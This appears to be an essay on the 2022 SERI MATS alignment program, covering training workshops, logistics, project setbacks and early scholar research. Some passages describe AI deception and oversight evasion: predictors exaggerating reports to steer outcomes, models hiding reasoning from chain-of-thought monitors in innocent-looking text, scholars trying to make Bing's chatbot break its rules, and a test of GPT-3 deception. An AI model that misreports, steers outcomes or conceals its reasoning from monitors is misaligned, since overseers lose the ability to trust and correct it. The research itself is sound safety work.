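The next exercise was the alignment game tree. Two or three people share a document, and one lists as many alignment proposals as possible. The others act as critics and write an objection under each proposal, the proposer adds a fix, and the critics attack the fix. For example, someone might propose rewarding a model whenever people approve of its answers. A critic objects that people will approve of a convincing lie. The proposer adds a second model to help people spot lies, and the critic asks why anyone should trust the second model. Wentworth told the groups to cover many proposals instead of pursuing one to the end. Four weeks later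 they repeated the exercise and looked for objections that had come up under many different proposals. He called these "taut constraints" and thought researchers had to face them directly, because a clever change to one proposal wouldn't remove them.

In the hypercomputer exercise, scholars imagined a device that runs any program in microseconds, however many steps it takes. They had to outline a program for a hard task, such as determining whether a neural network contains its own optimiser and what that optimiser optimises for. They could leave a function unwritten if they specified its inputs and outputs. With unlimited computing power, a scholar could search through every possible description of the network, but would still have to define an optimiser precisely enough for the program to recognise one. The exercise was meant to expose problems of this kind, which faster computers would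 not solve. The participant did not reach these problems because they could not think of any way to start a program.

In the more concrete ball-and-cup exercise, Wentworth set up a curved toy-car track on a table and showed the groups a metal ball that he would release at the top. They had to say how far from the table to place a cup so that the ball would land in it. They could ask for measurements, and he tested each guess. They aimed to succeed in as few tries as possible, ideally one.

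School physics gives a quick answer. Suppose the ball starts at a height *h* above the end of the track and leaves it horizontally at a height *H* above the floor. If all the energy of the drop became forward speed, the ball would leave at √(2*gh*), where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity. It would then fall for a time √(2*H*/*g*) and land at a distance

*d* = √(2*gh*) × √(2*H*/*g*) = 2√(*hH*)

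With made-up heights of 30 cm and 80 cm, this comes to about 98 cm. But a rolling ball also spins, and if it is solid and doesn't slip, the spin takes two-sevenths of the energy. The distance is then

*d* = 2√(5*hH*/7) ≈ 83 cm

A group that forgot the spin would miss by 15 cm. Friction and the flexing of the track would shorten the distance further, by an amount that is hard to calculate. Measuring the ball's speed *v* at the end of the track, if possible, would avoid most of these difficulties, because *d* = *v*√(2*H*/*g*) whatever happened on the way down. A good measurement can therefore replace the least reliable part of a theory, which matters in alignment because developers may not get a second try with a dangerous system.

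The second week was for experiments, and the third for writing. Scholars practised reading difficult texts with a specific example in mind, starting with Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, which says that any continuous function from a disk to itself leaves at least one point where it was. If the function turns the disk by 90 degrees, the centre stays put. Each scholar then chose a mathematical idea slightly beyond their grasp, learned it, and wrote an explanation. A partner read the draft and described the picture it brought to mind, so the writer could compare it with the one they intended. The participant found this useful but spent the week learning how transformers (the type of neural network behind most language models) work, and did not finish writing.

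In the fourth week, the groups turned intuitive concepts into mathematics. They defined the "boundary" of an agent, which Andrew Critch had argued would be a useful concept. Then they looked for mistakes in one group's definition and asked what would go wrong if an AI's safety depended on it. The participant had never tried anything like this and found ideas came quickly.

The fifth week covered strategy. In one workshop, scholars looked for a real-world analogy to an alignment proposal. Wentworth compared debate, in which two AI systems argue and a person judges, to a jury trial, and took the unreliability of juries as a bad sign for debate. In another workshop, scholars came up with ideas for instruments that would do for alignment what the microscope did for biology. They also wrote down everything they knew about alignment in a blank document. In the last week, they planned their own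 research, and Wentworth criticised the plans in front of the group.

### Too hard and too short

Experiment week went badly for several people. Scholars had to train a small network to recognise handwritten digits, then measure how sharply its loss rises when its parameters change. If the loss hardly rises in most directions, the network lies in a broad basin. Vivek Hebbar had argued in May 2022 that such basins are connected with the information a network discards.

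The standard tool is the Hessian, a table of second derivatives with one row and one column for each parameter:

*H*ᵢⱼ = ∂²*L*/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ

Its eigenvalues measure how steeply the loss *L* curves in different directions, and an eigenvalue near zero marks a flat one. Wentworth also offered a second method. Let *G* be the table of how each output changes with each parameter. If the loss is the sum of squared errors and the network fits its data perfectly, then

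*H* = 2*G*ᵀ*G*

so the directions that are flat by this measure are those in which a small step leaves every output unchanged, to a first approximation.

Although the mathematics is fairly short, the computation can take hours. A network with 40,000 parameters is small, yet its Hessian has 40,000² = 1.6 billion entries. Finding all the eigenvalues takes very roughly 40,000³, or 6.4 × 10¹³, operations. At one to ten billion operations a second, which was Wentworth's rule of thumb for an ordinary processor, that takes between 2 and 18 hours. A scholar who didn't work this out beforehand could easily spend the whole workshop waiting. Wentworth had set an optional exercise in estimating the size of every variable and the running time of every step before running the code.

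The participant did not get far with the experiment, or with interpreting its results two days later, and decided they might need to get better at such work to do good alignment research. Another person who had taken the course said they had struggled with much the same exercises. Wentworth agreed that many of the exercises had probably needed more time and attention than he had given them. He had since recorded lectures on the linear algebra involved, but too late for this cohort.

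Wentworth thought he had really mishandled only the conjecture workshop, in which scholars had to make a claim about an intuitive concept and then prove it with a formal definition. Many stopped at the definition. For example, a group might define a boundary as a set of variables through which every outside influence on an agent must pass. To make a conjecture, the group would have to add a claim that follows, such as that an AI that never changes those variables can't affect the agent. Wentworth had run the workshop before with people who were chosen differently and needed different help, and he had not stressed that a conjecture needs both assumptions and a conclusion.

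The failures were somewhat useful because they came before anyone had moved to Berkeley. The participant liked the workshops very much overall, and learned that they preferred theory and writing to experiments. It helps to learn this in November, when a scholar can still choose a suitable project. But an hour was too short for an exercise that required new mathematics and working code, and participants could have finished more of the workshops if there had been fewer. For summer 2023, the organisers shortened the training to four weeks but made the last two full-time (SERI MATS, 2023).

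### Living and working in Berkeley

During the eight-week research phase, scholars worked 40 hours a week in a shared office and lived in communal housing. *SERI ML Alignment Theory Scholars Program 2022* reports that the same arrangement had led to promising collaboration in the pilot. In winter, however, a very promising scholar with other commitments could work 20 hours a week, and an exceptional one might take part online.

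Seminars and workshops took place two or three times a week. The winter program included workshops on technical writing, research strategy and automated research tools. Scholars ran their own study groups on mechanistic interpretability, linear algebra and learning theory, and gave short "lightning talks" every week. In the office, some worked together to try to make Microsoft's new Bing chatbot break its rules. Scholars also organised trips to San Francisco and Yosemite National Park.

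Johannes C. Mayer, a summer scholar under Wentworth, wrote in *My advice for incoming SERI MATS scholars* (2023) that scholars could eat lunch and dinner every day at the offices of Lightcone Infrastructure. At these meals, Mayer most liked to join whatever conversation Wentworth was in. Mayer estimated that the meals provided at least 15% of the program's value, and probably much more. Jay Bailey, who took part the following winter, met a later collaborator in the Lightcone offices and wrote that their project would not have happened otherwise.

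Mayer also lost a lot of sleep because of this social life. Berkeley's effective altruists and rationalists (a community concerned with reasoning well) held many parties and other events early in the program, mostly late in the evening, and Mayer's team met at ten in the morning. Mayer needs more sleep than most people and got too little almost every day for the first three weeks. Sleeping too little then became a habit, even on evenings without events, and exercise and healthy eating suffered too. Mayer estimated that tiredness removed more than 20% of the value of Wentworth's workshops during that period. Mayer still thought that at least one of the parties had been worth it, and advised new scholars to get to know people early so that they would know whom to ask for help later.

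Most scholars probably lost less sleep than Mayer. Still, three weeks is more than a third of an eight-week program, and someone who moves to a new city, works full-time and lives with colleagues has few chances to recover. The organisers later had a full-time community manager, which was sensible because the program provided housing as well as offices.

#### Stipends and visas

The $16,000 stipend for the research phase works out at

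$16,000 ÷ (8 × 40 hours) = $50 an hour

with free housing on top. For the winter training, the $6,000 stipend came to between $50 and $100 an hour. This was generous enough for many people to take unpaid leave. But the summer scholars got the $16,000 only at the end, so anyone with rent to pay at home needed savings or the first $6,000 to last until then. The organisers had named financial insecurity as an obstacle they wanted to remove, and monthly payments would have removed more of it.

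Scholars from abroad could come on a B-1 visa, which covers short business visits, or under the visa waiver program if their country belonged to it. The organisers said that scholars could use B-1 visas because the program was a "scientific and educational seminar and independent research program". The United States processed waiver applications in three days, but a B-1 visa could take much longer, depending on the applicant's country. In summer 2022 only ten days separated the end of the sprint from the first day in Berkeley, so a scholar who needed a B-1 visa would have had to apply before knowing whether they had a place. The winter timetable left two months between the acceptances and the move.

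The waiver allowed a stay of up to 90 days, compared with 180 on a B-1 visa. This was a drawback for scholars who did well, because a two-month extension from 24 February would last until late April, and someone who arrived on 3 January could stay only until about 2 April. London therefore solved a practical problem as well as serving as a second base. MATS now provides J-1 exchange visitor visas.

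### Projects that went wrong

Eight weeks leave little time to recover from a bad choice of project. Three scholars in Wentworth's summer stream wrote about their mistakes while the program was still running. Garrett, Chu and Johannes, in *How (not) to choose a research project*, described how they had dropped two projects in about three weeks and started on a third. (Johannes is probably Mayer.)

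Their original plan was to develop a general method for finding "True Names", Wentworth's term for mathematical definitions that capture an intuitive concept so well that they hold up under pressure. They would try it first on simple concepts such as roundness, then on agency or optimisation. Wentworth called the idea "the best he's heard yet", which excited them. They gave it up after reading a probability textbook by the physicist E. T. Jaynes and talking to Alex Turner, a researcher who became a mentor that winter. The only test they had thought of was asking people to use the method and seeing how well they did, which would have shown little about whether it worked for alignment. They concluded that technical research is probably in trouble when it looks a lot like psychology and academic philosophy.

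They had also misread the praise, as newcomers who want encouragement easily can. Wentworth had called their plan the best so far, but they explained in a coded footnote that it was among the first projects he had looked at and that the others were even worse.

Next they wanted to improve information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing reveals about another, by borrowing from two newer theories of reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky asked for a concrete example of how this would help solve alignment. They didn't have one, so they dropped that project too.

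The third project began with a language model that developers had trained further by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for success at a task and seems to make it behave more like an agent. The team planned to compare the model's parameters before and after this training to learn which computations make something an agent.

A commenter doubted that the team could tell, because the same training also changes a model's abilities and goals and shifts some parameters for no important reason. The commenter suggested extra experiments to separate these effects. The team could retrain an already agent-like model towards a new goal that required no new skills, which would show what a change of goal looks like. It could also improve a model's performance without reinforcement learning, to see what a change in ability looks like. Very small networks would be easier to study in both cases.

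Garrett and colleagues had already considered such variations. They also planned to restore parts of the network to their earlier state and watch how its behaviour changed. If the model played chess, it might choose different moves or produce something that wasn't a move. The commenter compared this to learning how an early computer divides numbers by disturbing its atoms, without knowing that it contains transistors or even exactly what division is. The commenter was probably right that the team needed a better definition of agency. But the third project was still an improvement, because the team could run it and be surprised by the results, which it could hardly have done with the other two.

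The team's method of searching for a topic was partly to blame. Each member drew a tree with "Alignment" at the top, the problems that make it hard below, and under each of these the problems that someone would have to solve first. They then merged the trees and looked for problems that appeared in many places. To avoid copying others, they had not consulted any existing research. They later thought they should have made one tree before reading and another afterwards, to include the difficulties that researchers had actually run into. They still preferred this method to the game tree they had also tried, which mostly produced arguments about individual proposals. Wentworth returned to the game tree in the winter workshops, but he called it a "problem tree" and asked scholars to look at published objections beforehand, so he may have learned from the summer.

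Searching for the single most important problem in alignment was another of their mistakes, because newcomers can't reliably identify it and the attempt left them short of ideas. They came to prefer choosing any of several very important problems that they had a clever way to make progress on. They also wrote rules for themselves, such as getting quick feedback, choosing experiments that would teach them something even if their hypothesis was wrong, and taking it seriously when a listener says a project makes no sense. Chu added five more rules within minutes by putting on a hat like Wentworth's and pretending to be him. Scholars had practised something similar in an earlier workshop, where they predicted what Wentworth would say about one another's ideas.

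Dane Sherburn, another 2022 scholar, used similar tests, according to *11 heuristics for choosing (alignment) research projects*. He asked whether there was a believable story in which the project reduced the risk from AI, whether a few sentences could explain the question, and whether any possible result would change his mind. The information theory project failed the first test because the team could not give Yudkowsky an example.

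Some of the trouble came from Wentworth choosing the teams by drawing names from a hat. Garrett ended up with one teammate who was recovering from COVID-19 and another who was too busy rescuing other projects. The scholars put up with this until someone pointed out that they could ask for a change, and Wentworth readily agreed to one. Mayer later told new scholars to try to fix whatever wasn't working, in the office as well as in their research.

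#### A winter without a project

The following winter, Bailey had almost the opposite difficulties, because the mentor supplied the projects. In *Reflections on my first year of AI safety research*, Bailey recalled applying to a wide range of mentors, mainly to get into the program. Owain Evans and Beth Barnes both offered Bailey a place. Bailey chose Evans without consulting either of them, and didn't know that Barnes's team was already testing GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, for dangerous abilities.

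Evans had a list of projects for teams to work on under his supervision, but they weren't ready when the scholars arrived. While they waited, Bailey and another scholar tested whether GPT-3, an earlier OpenAI model, became better at deception if it reasoned step by step before answering. It did, and they wrote up the result within a day or two. Evans asked them not to publish because he feared it would help others make models more capable. Bailey thought the danger was small but accepted the decision, and afterwards felt less inclined to start things independently.

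Bailey, a software engineer, spent much of the remaining time studying mathematics, because many people around the program wanted to solve the whole alignment problem and seemed to need mathematics to do it. Bailey later called this counterproductive and said that not much got done that winter. The mathematics helped when Bailey later took up mechanistic interpretability, though a shorter course would have been enough.

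Bailey took much of the blame, fairly, because talking to each mentor beforehand might have changed the choice. But the organisers and Evans could have prevented the worst of it. The scholars had trained online for six weeks, and having a project ready on 3 January would have left less time for doubt. Mentors chose the initial direction, so any delay by a mentor used up part of the scholar's eight weeks.

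### Support that mentors could not see

The Scholar Support team, new that winter, was there to help with problems like these. Its staff met scholars individually to plan their research, find out why they were stuck, and help them organise their time.

Mentors had little time to help scholars with problems such as three weeks of bad sleep or a month spent on the wrong project. They also helped decide who got an extension, so scholars had a good reason not to tell them about such problems, even though mentors were best able to judge how much the problems mattered.

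Ryan Kidd gave the general argument for separating evaluation from support in *Air-gapping evaluation and support* (2022), published a week before the winter scholars arrived in Berkeley. He borrowed the term "air gap" from computing, where it means that a computer has no connection to any network. An evaluator, such as an employer or an examiner, has to look for people's flaws, and does this best with as much information as possible. A supporter, such as a counsellor, has to help people overcome their flaws, which is possible only if those people speak openly. If supporters pass on what they hear, people stop confiding in them and can no longer be helped.

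Kidd thought an evaluator's promise not to hold a confession against anyone would be hard to enforce convincingly, since even a fair evaluator may be influenced without noticing, and some weaknesses do affect a person's work. He preferred that supporters keep what they heard confidential, except where sharing it might prevent harm to others. This also benefits evaluators, because the candidates they see have had help.

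Such a separation is hard to maintain. Kidd cited the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team as an example of the confidential support he wanted more of, and a commenter objected that this team was not air-gapped at all. At MATS, the support staff belonged to the same small organisation that ran admissions and dealt with the funders, and many of them probably ate and worked beside the mentors, so scholars had to rely on their discretion. Even so, this was a clear improvement on the summer, when a scholar in trouble could turn only to the mentor, other scholars or the people running the program.

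The best figures on how scholars used the service come from the next cohort, in summer 2023. According to MATS, 49 of the 60 scholars met a support specialist at least once, for an average of 3.4 hours over the program. On average, scholars thought the help had gained them 22 productive hours, or about 7% of an eight-week research phase, and rated their likelihood of recommending it at 7.9 out of 10. They put its value at $3,705 on average, but the median was $750, so a few scholars must have valued it very highly. That is plausible for a service that mainly helps people who are stuck. These are scholars' own guesses, and most people find it hard to say how much they would have done without help.

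### Breadth, depth and originality

In April 2023 Roman Leventov, a software engineer who wrote about alignment on LessWrong, published *An open letter to SERI MATS program organisers*. He argued that the program should teach much more philosophy of science, the study of what makes a theory or an experiment trustworthy.

Leventov believed that independent alignment researchers needed this more than most scientists did, because their field had no settled methods, the concept of risk itself was poorly understood, and their subject overlapped with ethics. Researchers at AI companies could at least test their ideas repeatedly on models, but independent researchers usually could not. Leventov complained that much of the alignment work on LessWrong was argued from intuition instead of established science, and that later researchers therefore couldn't build on it.

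University students are supposed to learn good method from their supervisors over several years. Leventov doubted that this worked well even at universities, since it depends on the supervisor's own method, and thought it even less likely to work in a program lasting a few months. Leventov therefore thought the program should teach method directly, but found only two seminars in the winter cohort that came close: one on technical writing and a debate on how much to invest in interpretability. In the letter, Leventov asked for additional seminars on scientific method, research strategy and ethics, preferably without cutting anything else.

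Leventov also argued in the letter, more disputably, that newcomers should study cognitive science instead of taking so many machine learning courses, and that they paid too much attention to language models, which another type of system might soon replace. One commenter found the letter "just wrong" in several ways, writing that engineering makes people think concretely, that quick experiments make it harder to stay wrong, and that learning to align today's systems would be excellent practice for aligning their successors. Leventov answered that people could learn the lessons of engineering faster by reading about others' mistakes than by making their own.

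The commenter made the stronger case about language models. The five most cited papers that MATS features from the winter cohort are all about them, although citations don't measure whether a paper made AI safer. Leventov was more convincing about method. Garrett's team had twice chosen a project without asking how they would know if it was working, which is a basic question in the philosophy of science. They learned to ask it from conversations with Turner and Yudkowsky, so informal teaching can work, but not every scholar could count on meeting a researcher who would ask the right question in time.

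Kidd replied that the program already taught much of this. It relied on mentorship, a curriculum of seminars, workshops and study groups, and individual support, and used all of them to develop what he called the "T-model of research":

- Breadth means surveying the literature, collecting useful methods from many subjects and noticing gaps.
- Depth means forming a hypothesis that someone can test, carrying out the research, and stopping at set points to check whether it is still worth continuing.
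- Originality means working out how AI could cause a disaster and reasoning backwards from there to a problem that a researcher can tackle now.

Wentworth's scholars had used the game tree and the hypercomputer exercise to practise several techniques that Kidd later included under originality. The winter program had also held several workshops on research strategy, and its support staff had discussed strategy with scholars privately.

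Leventov accepted that the organisers were already doing most of what the letter had asked for, but pointed out that outsiders couldn't see it. They still disagreed about originality. Leventov thought that because the field had limited people and time, it should develop and combine only about five to seven basic approaches to alignment, or perhaps fewer. Kidd thought the field might need a radically new approach, though he denied that the program tried to maximise originality. He also declined to make ethics part of the general curriculum, because scholars whose projects required it could study it themselves. Leventov suggested inviting Thomas Metzinger and Andy Clark, two philosophers of mind. Kidd thought they could give interesting seminars, but worried that scholars might come to imagine AI systems as more human than they are.

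About two weeks later, in a comment on *How MATS addresses “mass movement building” concerns*, Kidd described the T-model again. He called its third part "epistemology" (the study of knowledge) instead of "originality", but listed the same techniques under it.

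## Theoretical work by the early scholars

Scholars published most of their theoretical work as forum posts, often before they were sure it was right, and other researchers then looked for mistakes. Within a few months, most supporters of one idea, including its author, had abandoned it. Another idea became a conference paper, and a third anticipated a method that researchers at the leading AI companies now recommend.

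### Why some solutions are flat

A large network trained on a small set of data has more parameters than it needs, so many different settings fit the data equally well but can behave quite differently on new inputs. Some researchers think gradient descent favours broad, flat basins, where the parameters can change a good deal without raising the loss, because these basins take up more of the parameter space. Rohin Shah, an alignment researcher, said this would matter because someone who understood flatness might be able to predict what kind of model training will find, such as whether it will be deceptive. Shah did not think the evidence showed conclusively that gradient descent favours flat basins.

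In *Information Loss --> Basin flatness*, Vivek Hebbar tried to explain what makes a basin flat. Hubinger supervised the work. Hebbar published it on 21 May 2022, about two weeks before the summer cohort began its training, so it almost certainly came out of the pilot.

In Shah's simplified version, a model has three parameters and predicts θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + θ₃x₃. A training example with the input (1, 0, 0) and the correct answer 5 fixes θ₁ at 5. A second example with the input (0, 1, 0) fixes θ₂ and leaves only θ₃ free. But if the second input is (2, 0, 0), with the answer 10, the example is redundant because θ₁ is already fixed at 5, and θ₂ and θ₃ both stay free. In general, *k* independent examples leave *N* − *k* free directions among *N* parameters, and each of the *k* that is redundant leaves one more.

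In a real network the same reasoning holds for very small changes. The rows of *G*, the table that Wentworth later used in his workshop, take the place of the inputs. Each row is the gradient of the network's output on one example. If *fᵢ* is that output and *yᵢ* the correct answer, the Hessian of the squared-error loss is

*H* = 2*G*ᵀ*G* + 2 Σᵢ (*fᵢ* − *yᵢ*) ∇²*fᵢ*

At a perfect fit every *fᵢ* equals *yᵢ*, so the second part disappears. A small step *v* then raises the loss by about

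½*v*ᵀ*Hv* = |*Gv*|²

This is zero exactly when *Gv* = 0, so the Hessian and *G* have the same rank, which is the number of independent directions in which a step has an effect. The more redundant the gradients are, the lower the rank and the flatter the basin.

Hebbar then asked why gradients would be redundant in practice. Suppose a network that predicts house prices reduces every house to its floor area at some layer. Later layers then treat two houses with the same area identically, so the houses' gradients can differ only in the parameters before that layer. If 20 houses have the same area and the network has only 10 earlier parameters, at most 11 of the 20 gradients can be independent, so at least nine are redundant. The effect is stronger in networks with ReLUs, units that output zero whenever their input is negative, because they also pass back no gradient when this happens. Hebbar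 concluded that networks that discard information, especially in their early layers, tend to lie in flat basins.

The first experiments did not fit this explanation well. In networks with about 20 parameters and four training examples, the number of free directions hardly predicted which solution training would find. In further tests, networks with more spare parameters were less likely to end up in the especially flat basins. Hebbar reported these results in the post and admitted they were confusing. Oliver Sourbut, who had also taken part in the pilot's trial, suggested that the flattest basins might each be large but so rare that their total volume is small.

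Spencer Becker-Kahn, another of Hubinger's scholars, criticised the mathematics in comments and then in a longer critique that September. He argued that the central result was a standard fact of differential geometry, the submersion theorem, and that Hebbar had not treated it carefully enough. At a minimum where the fit is imperfect, the second part of the formula for *H* may not be zero. Hebbar accepted this and limited the claim to perfect fits.

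Even at a perfect fit, low rank does not guarantee a large set of solutions. For example, a network with parameters *a* and *b* might output *a*² + *b*² on its single training example, where the correct output is 0. At *a* = *b* = 0 the gradient is zero, so both directions look flat. But no other setting gives the correct output, and the loss rises in every direction, though very slowly at first. Rank is therefore a weak guide to the size of a basin, since it sets only an upper limit on the number of free directions, as Hebbar had noted in the post.

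Becker-Kahn objected more broadly that the written argument used nothing specific to neural networks. It would apply to almost any smooth function, so it was unlikely to explain anything surprising about deep learning. A better argument would have to use facts about how developers initialise networks, how gradient descent moves or how the layers fit together. Becker-Kahn also pointed out that the theorem applies only when there are more parameters than constraints from the data, which is often not the case. Another reader added that Hebbar had grouped models by their behaviour on the training data alone, so a group could include models that behave absurdly on every other input.

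Hebbar replied that the part about ReLUs did depend on the structure of networks, but no longer thought the exact claim was relevant to practical networks. Hebbar also wrote that the post had not held up well and that publishing it so quickly had perhaps been a mistake. That seems too harsh, because the derivation is correct where it applies, and publishing early let Hebbar find out within months that the harder part of the argument was missing.

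Researchers have since approached the same geometry with singular learning theory, a theory of Bayesian statistics that applies to deep networks. In the podcast interview *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet* (AXRP, 2024), Murfet discusses how to estimate the local learning coefficient, which measures how fast the region of low loss around a solution shrinks as the permitted loss falls. Unlike the rank of the Hessian, the coefficient can distinguish directions in which the loss stays constant from those in which it rises slowly.

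### Predictions that change what they predict

Johannes Treutlein and Rubi Hudson studied a different kind of hidden incentive, in an AI that only makes predictions. Such a system can still affect the world, because people act on its predictions. If it predicts that a bank will fail, the bank's customers may withdraw their money and make the prediction come true.

Treutlein was one of Hubinger's summer scholars. Hudson worked under Leo Gao, who was not on the winter list of mentors, so Hudson probably took part that summer too. They published their first results as a forum post in December 2022 and expanded them into a paper for the 2023 conference on Uncertainty in Artificial Intelligence. The paper, *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023), asks whether any method of scoring predictions would lead an AI to report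 honestly when its report affects the outcome.

Developers can train a predictor by giving it a score for each prediction. A scoring rule is strictly proper if a forecaster who can't influence the event gets the best expected score only by reporting exactly what it believes. Squared error is one such rule, with a lower score being better. If the event's true probability is *q* and the forecaster reports *p*, the expected squared error is

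*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

The first part measures how far the report is from the truth, and the second measures how unpredictable the event is. A forecaster who cannot influence the event can reduce only the first part, by reporting *q*.

Now suppose that reporting *p* makes the true probability 0.3 + 0.5*p*. An honest report has to remain correct after the forecaster has made it, so it must satisfy *p* = 0.3 + 0.5*p*, which gives 0.6. Such a report is called a fixed point. But the forecaster can get a lower error by exaggerating:

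| Report | True probability after the report | Error from inaccuracy | Error from unpredictability | Expected squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.01 | 0.21 | 0.22 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 |

The total is 0.3 − 0.1*p*, so the forecaster does best by declaring the event certain, even though it correctly estimates a 20% chance that the event won't happen. Declaring certainty makes the outcome easier to predict, which improves the total by more than the inaccuracy worsens it.

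The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, penalizes false certainty much more heavily. In the same example, the best report under that rule is about 0.82 and the true probability is about 0.71, so the forecaster is still knowingly wrong by 11 percentage points.

Treutlein and Hudson proved that these cases are typical. Any strictly proper rule, written so that higher scores are better, has the form

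*S*(*p*, *q*) = *G*(*p*) + *g*(*p*)(*q* − *p*)

where *G* is a strictly convex (upward-curving) function and *g* is its slope. If *f*(*p*) is the true probability after a report of *p*, then at the best report between 0 and 1

*p* − *f*(*p*) = *f*′(*p*) *g*(*p*) / *g*′(*p*)

The left side is the gap between the forecaster's report and its actual belief. The report is therefore honest only if the forecaster has no influence at that point (*f*′ = 0) or if *g* happens to be zero there, which for the two rules above occurs only at 50%.

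The formula also suggests a remedy. With *g*(*p*) = *e*^(*Kp*), the ratio *g*/*g*′ is always 1/*K*, so a large enough *K* makes the lie as small as the developers like. If *K* is 100 and the forecaster's influence is the same as in the example, the error is at most half a percentage point. But the same small error then costs the forecaster about 17 million times as much near a probability of two-thirds as near one-half:

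*e*^(100 × (2/3 − 1/2)) ≈ 1.7 × 10⁷

A model trained this way would learn very little about events with even odds. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every rule with such a strong guarantee has a similar defect, and that no rule can provide the guarantee when there are three or more possible outcomes. They also simulated 948 random cases with five outcomes under a quadratic rule. The average distance between the reported and actual probabilities was 0.10, so the problem was not confined to contrived examples.

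One commenter on the first version wondered whether a rule could give every honest report the same expected score, which would remove the reason to prefer a predictable world. But *G* would then be flat, and it must be curved for a rule to be strictly proper, so this change would also remove the incentive to be honest.

Training works better if developers treat the outcome as given each time they adjust the prediction, so that the model doesn't benefit from its influence on the outcome. Treutlein and Hudson studied this approach in a follow-up post, *stop gradients lead to fixed point predictions*. In the example, a first report of 0 makes the true probability 0.3. Training then moves the report to 0.3, which changes the true probability to 0.45, and further steps raise it to 0.525, 0.5625 and eventually 0.6.

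The prediction is now honest, but it could still cause harm. The paper's example of a bank run has three fixed points, at 10%, 60% and 90%. Repeating the steps above leads to 10% from any starting report below 60%, and to 90% from any above it. Whether the bank survives could then depend on where training happened to start. This is still better than a model that is trained to steer towards whichever outcome scores best.

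After publishing the first post, Treutlein and Hudson learned that machine learning researchers had been studying closely related questions since 2020 under the name "performative prediction". That work took the scoring method as fixed and had not examined which methods reward honesty, so Treutlein and Hudson could keep most of their results and explain what was new. Their model is a simplification because it assumes that an AI has definite beliefs, knows how its reports will affect the world and maximises its expected score. Hudson later studied a related setting, in which someone uses predictions to choose between actions, and found that developers can remove the incentive there by making several predictors compete for a fixed total reward.

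Both scholars were also among Hubinger's co-authors on *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023), a long study of how people might safely use a powerful AI that only predicts. They might, for instance, ask it for the text of an excellent alignment paper from some years in the future. But the model must also predict who wrote the paper, and if such a paper is very unlikely to come from people, the model may imitate a dangerous AI that could have written it. This risk grows as the request becomes more improbable, but it may still be worth taking if the model assigns a probability well under 50% to a malign superintelligence already existing.

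This strategy needs a model that predicts the world without trying to change it. The work on scoring rules identified one way developers could fail to get such a model even if they rewarded only accurate predictions. This precisely answered a small part of Hubinger's question.

### Reading a model's reasoning

Language models do better on many problems if they write out their reasoning before answering. By the summer of 2022, this had led to record results on several tests of logical reasoning, including just over 50% on a difficult set of mathematics problems. Tamera Lanham, a scholar in the summer cohort, thought that the written reasoning could also make models safer. If a model had to reason in readable language, a person or another program might detect a plan to deceive people or gain power before the model carried it out.

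Lanham published this proposal on 3 August 2022 under the name "externalized reasoning oversight". She began thinking about it while applying to the program. She was in the language-model stream and discussed the work with several mentors, among them Alex Gray, William Saunders, Gao and Hubinger. She also thanked the people she lived with, including Hebbar and Peter Barnett.

The proposal depends on the written reasoning actually producing the answer. A model could settle on an answer internally and then write a plausible justification, as people often do. Lanham therefore wanted tests of "authenticity". Researchers can check by changing the text. Suppose a model writes that four boxes of 12 eggs make 48 eggs. A researcher changes the 12 to 10 and lets the model continue. If it still answers 48, the written calculation was probably not the source of the answer. Lanham kept her own list of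 tests in a separate document behind a small puzzle, so that web crawlers would not add it to the training data of future models.

Developers might also have to build models that pass such tests. Lanham suggested giving a model fewer layers, so that it could do fewer steps of computation internally and would need the written text for the rest. She also suggested training it against a second network that tries to predict the final answer from the model's internal activity partway through its reasoning. If the second network can't predict the answer, the model has probably not reached one yet.

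Finally, a person or an automated monitor has to read the reasoning. The monitor could block an action whenever the text before it contained something alarming. Developers could also train the model to reason in ways that people approve of, but Lanham warned that this might teach it to hide its real reasoning, perhaps by encoding it in innocent-looking sentences.

John Wentworth objected that the most dangerous plans might contain nothing alarming. Most of the species that people have driven to extinction died out because people changed their environment for other purposes, without thinking about the animals. An AI might similarly destroy humanity as a side effect of a huge engineering project. Its reasoning would be entirely about engineering, and the monitor would have to work out the consequences itself. Lanham replied that she was trying to prevent one especially harmful kind of failure,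 in which a model reasons in ways people would reject, and that other failures would need other methods. Her reply is fair, but it means that finding nothing alarming in a model's thoughts could not establish that its plans were safe.

Other commenters doubted that readable reasoning would remain competitive. Many decisions are easier to make than to explain, and a model rewarded only for correct answers would gain by packing more meaning into each word than a human could follow. One also argued that testing whether the reasoning was authentic might be as hard as interpretability, since a researcher would have to know what the model was really thinking to compare it with the text. The egg example suggests this is too pessimistic for simple cases, because a failed test can expose false reasoning without revealing the true reasoning, although a passed test proves much less.

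Lanham went on to a research residency at Anthropic and in July 2023 published another post, on measuring and improving how faithfully a model's written reasoning reflects how it reaches its answers. The research organisation Ought was already pursuing the same general idea by trying to supervise the process by which models reach their answers, and said so in a comment on her proposal.

By 2025 the idea had become part of mainstream AI safety. Many of the most capable models now reason at length in text, and researchers from several leading companies have jointly recommended monitoring this reasoning alongside other safety methods. They also warn that monitors will miss some misbehaviour and that the opportunity to monitor reasoning may not last. Training can push models to disguise their reasoning, as Lanham feared, and new designs could let them reason through internal numbers instead of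 words. Some researchers have therefore returned to what she called the second condition. *Architectures for Increased Externalisation of Reasoning* proposes searching for designs that make models do more of their reasoning in text. Others would rather improve the tools for reading models' internal activity, because no text will ever contain all of a model's computation.

### Shard theory

Alex Turner and Quintin Pope developed shard theory, an account of how people and AI systems come to value things. Neither was a mentor in the summer of 2022, but a group of scholars in Wentworth's stream worked on the theory that summer as "Team Shard". David Udell, a member of the group, published an overview of the theory in August.

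According to shard theory, a reward in reinforcement learning strengthens whatever computations came just before it, and the system's values grow out of the computations that survive. On this account, a system trained by rewards won't necessarily want to be rewarded.

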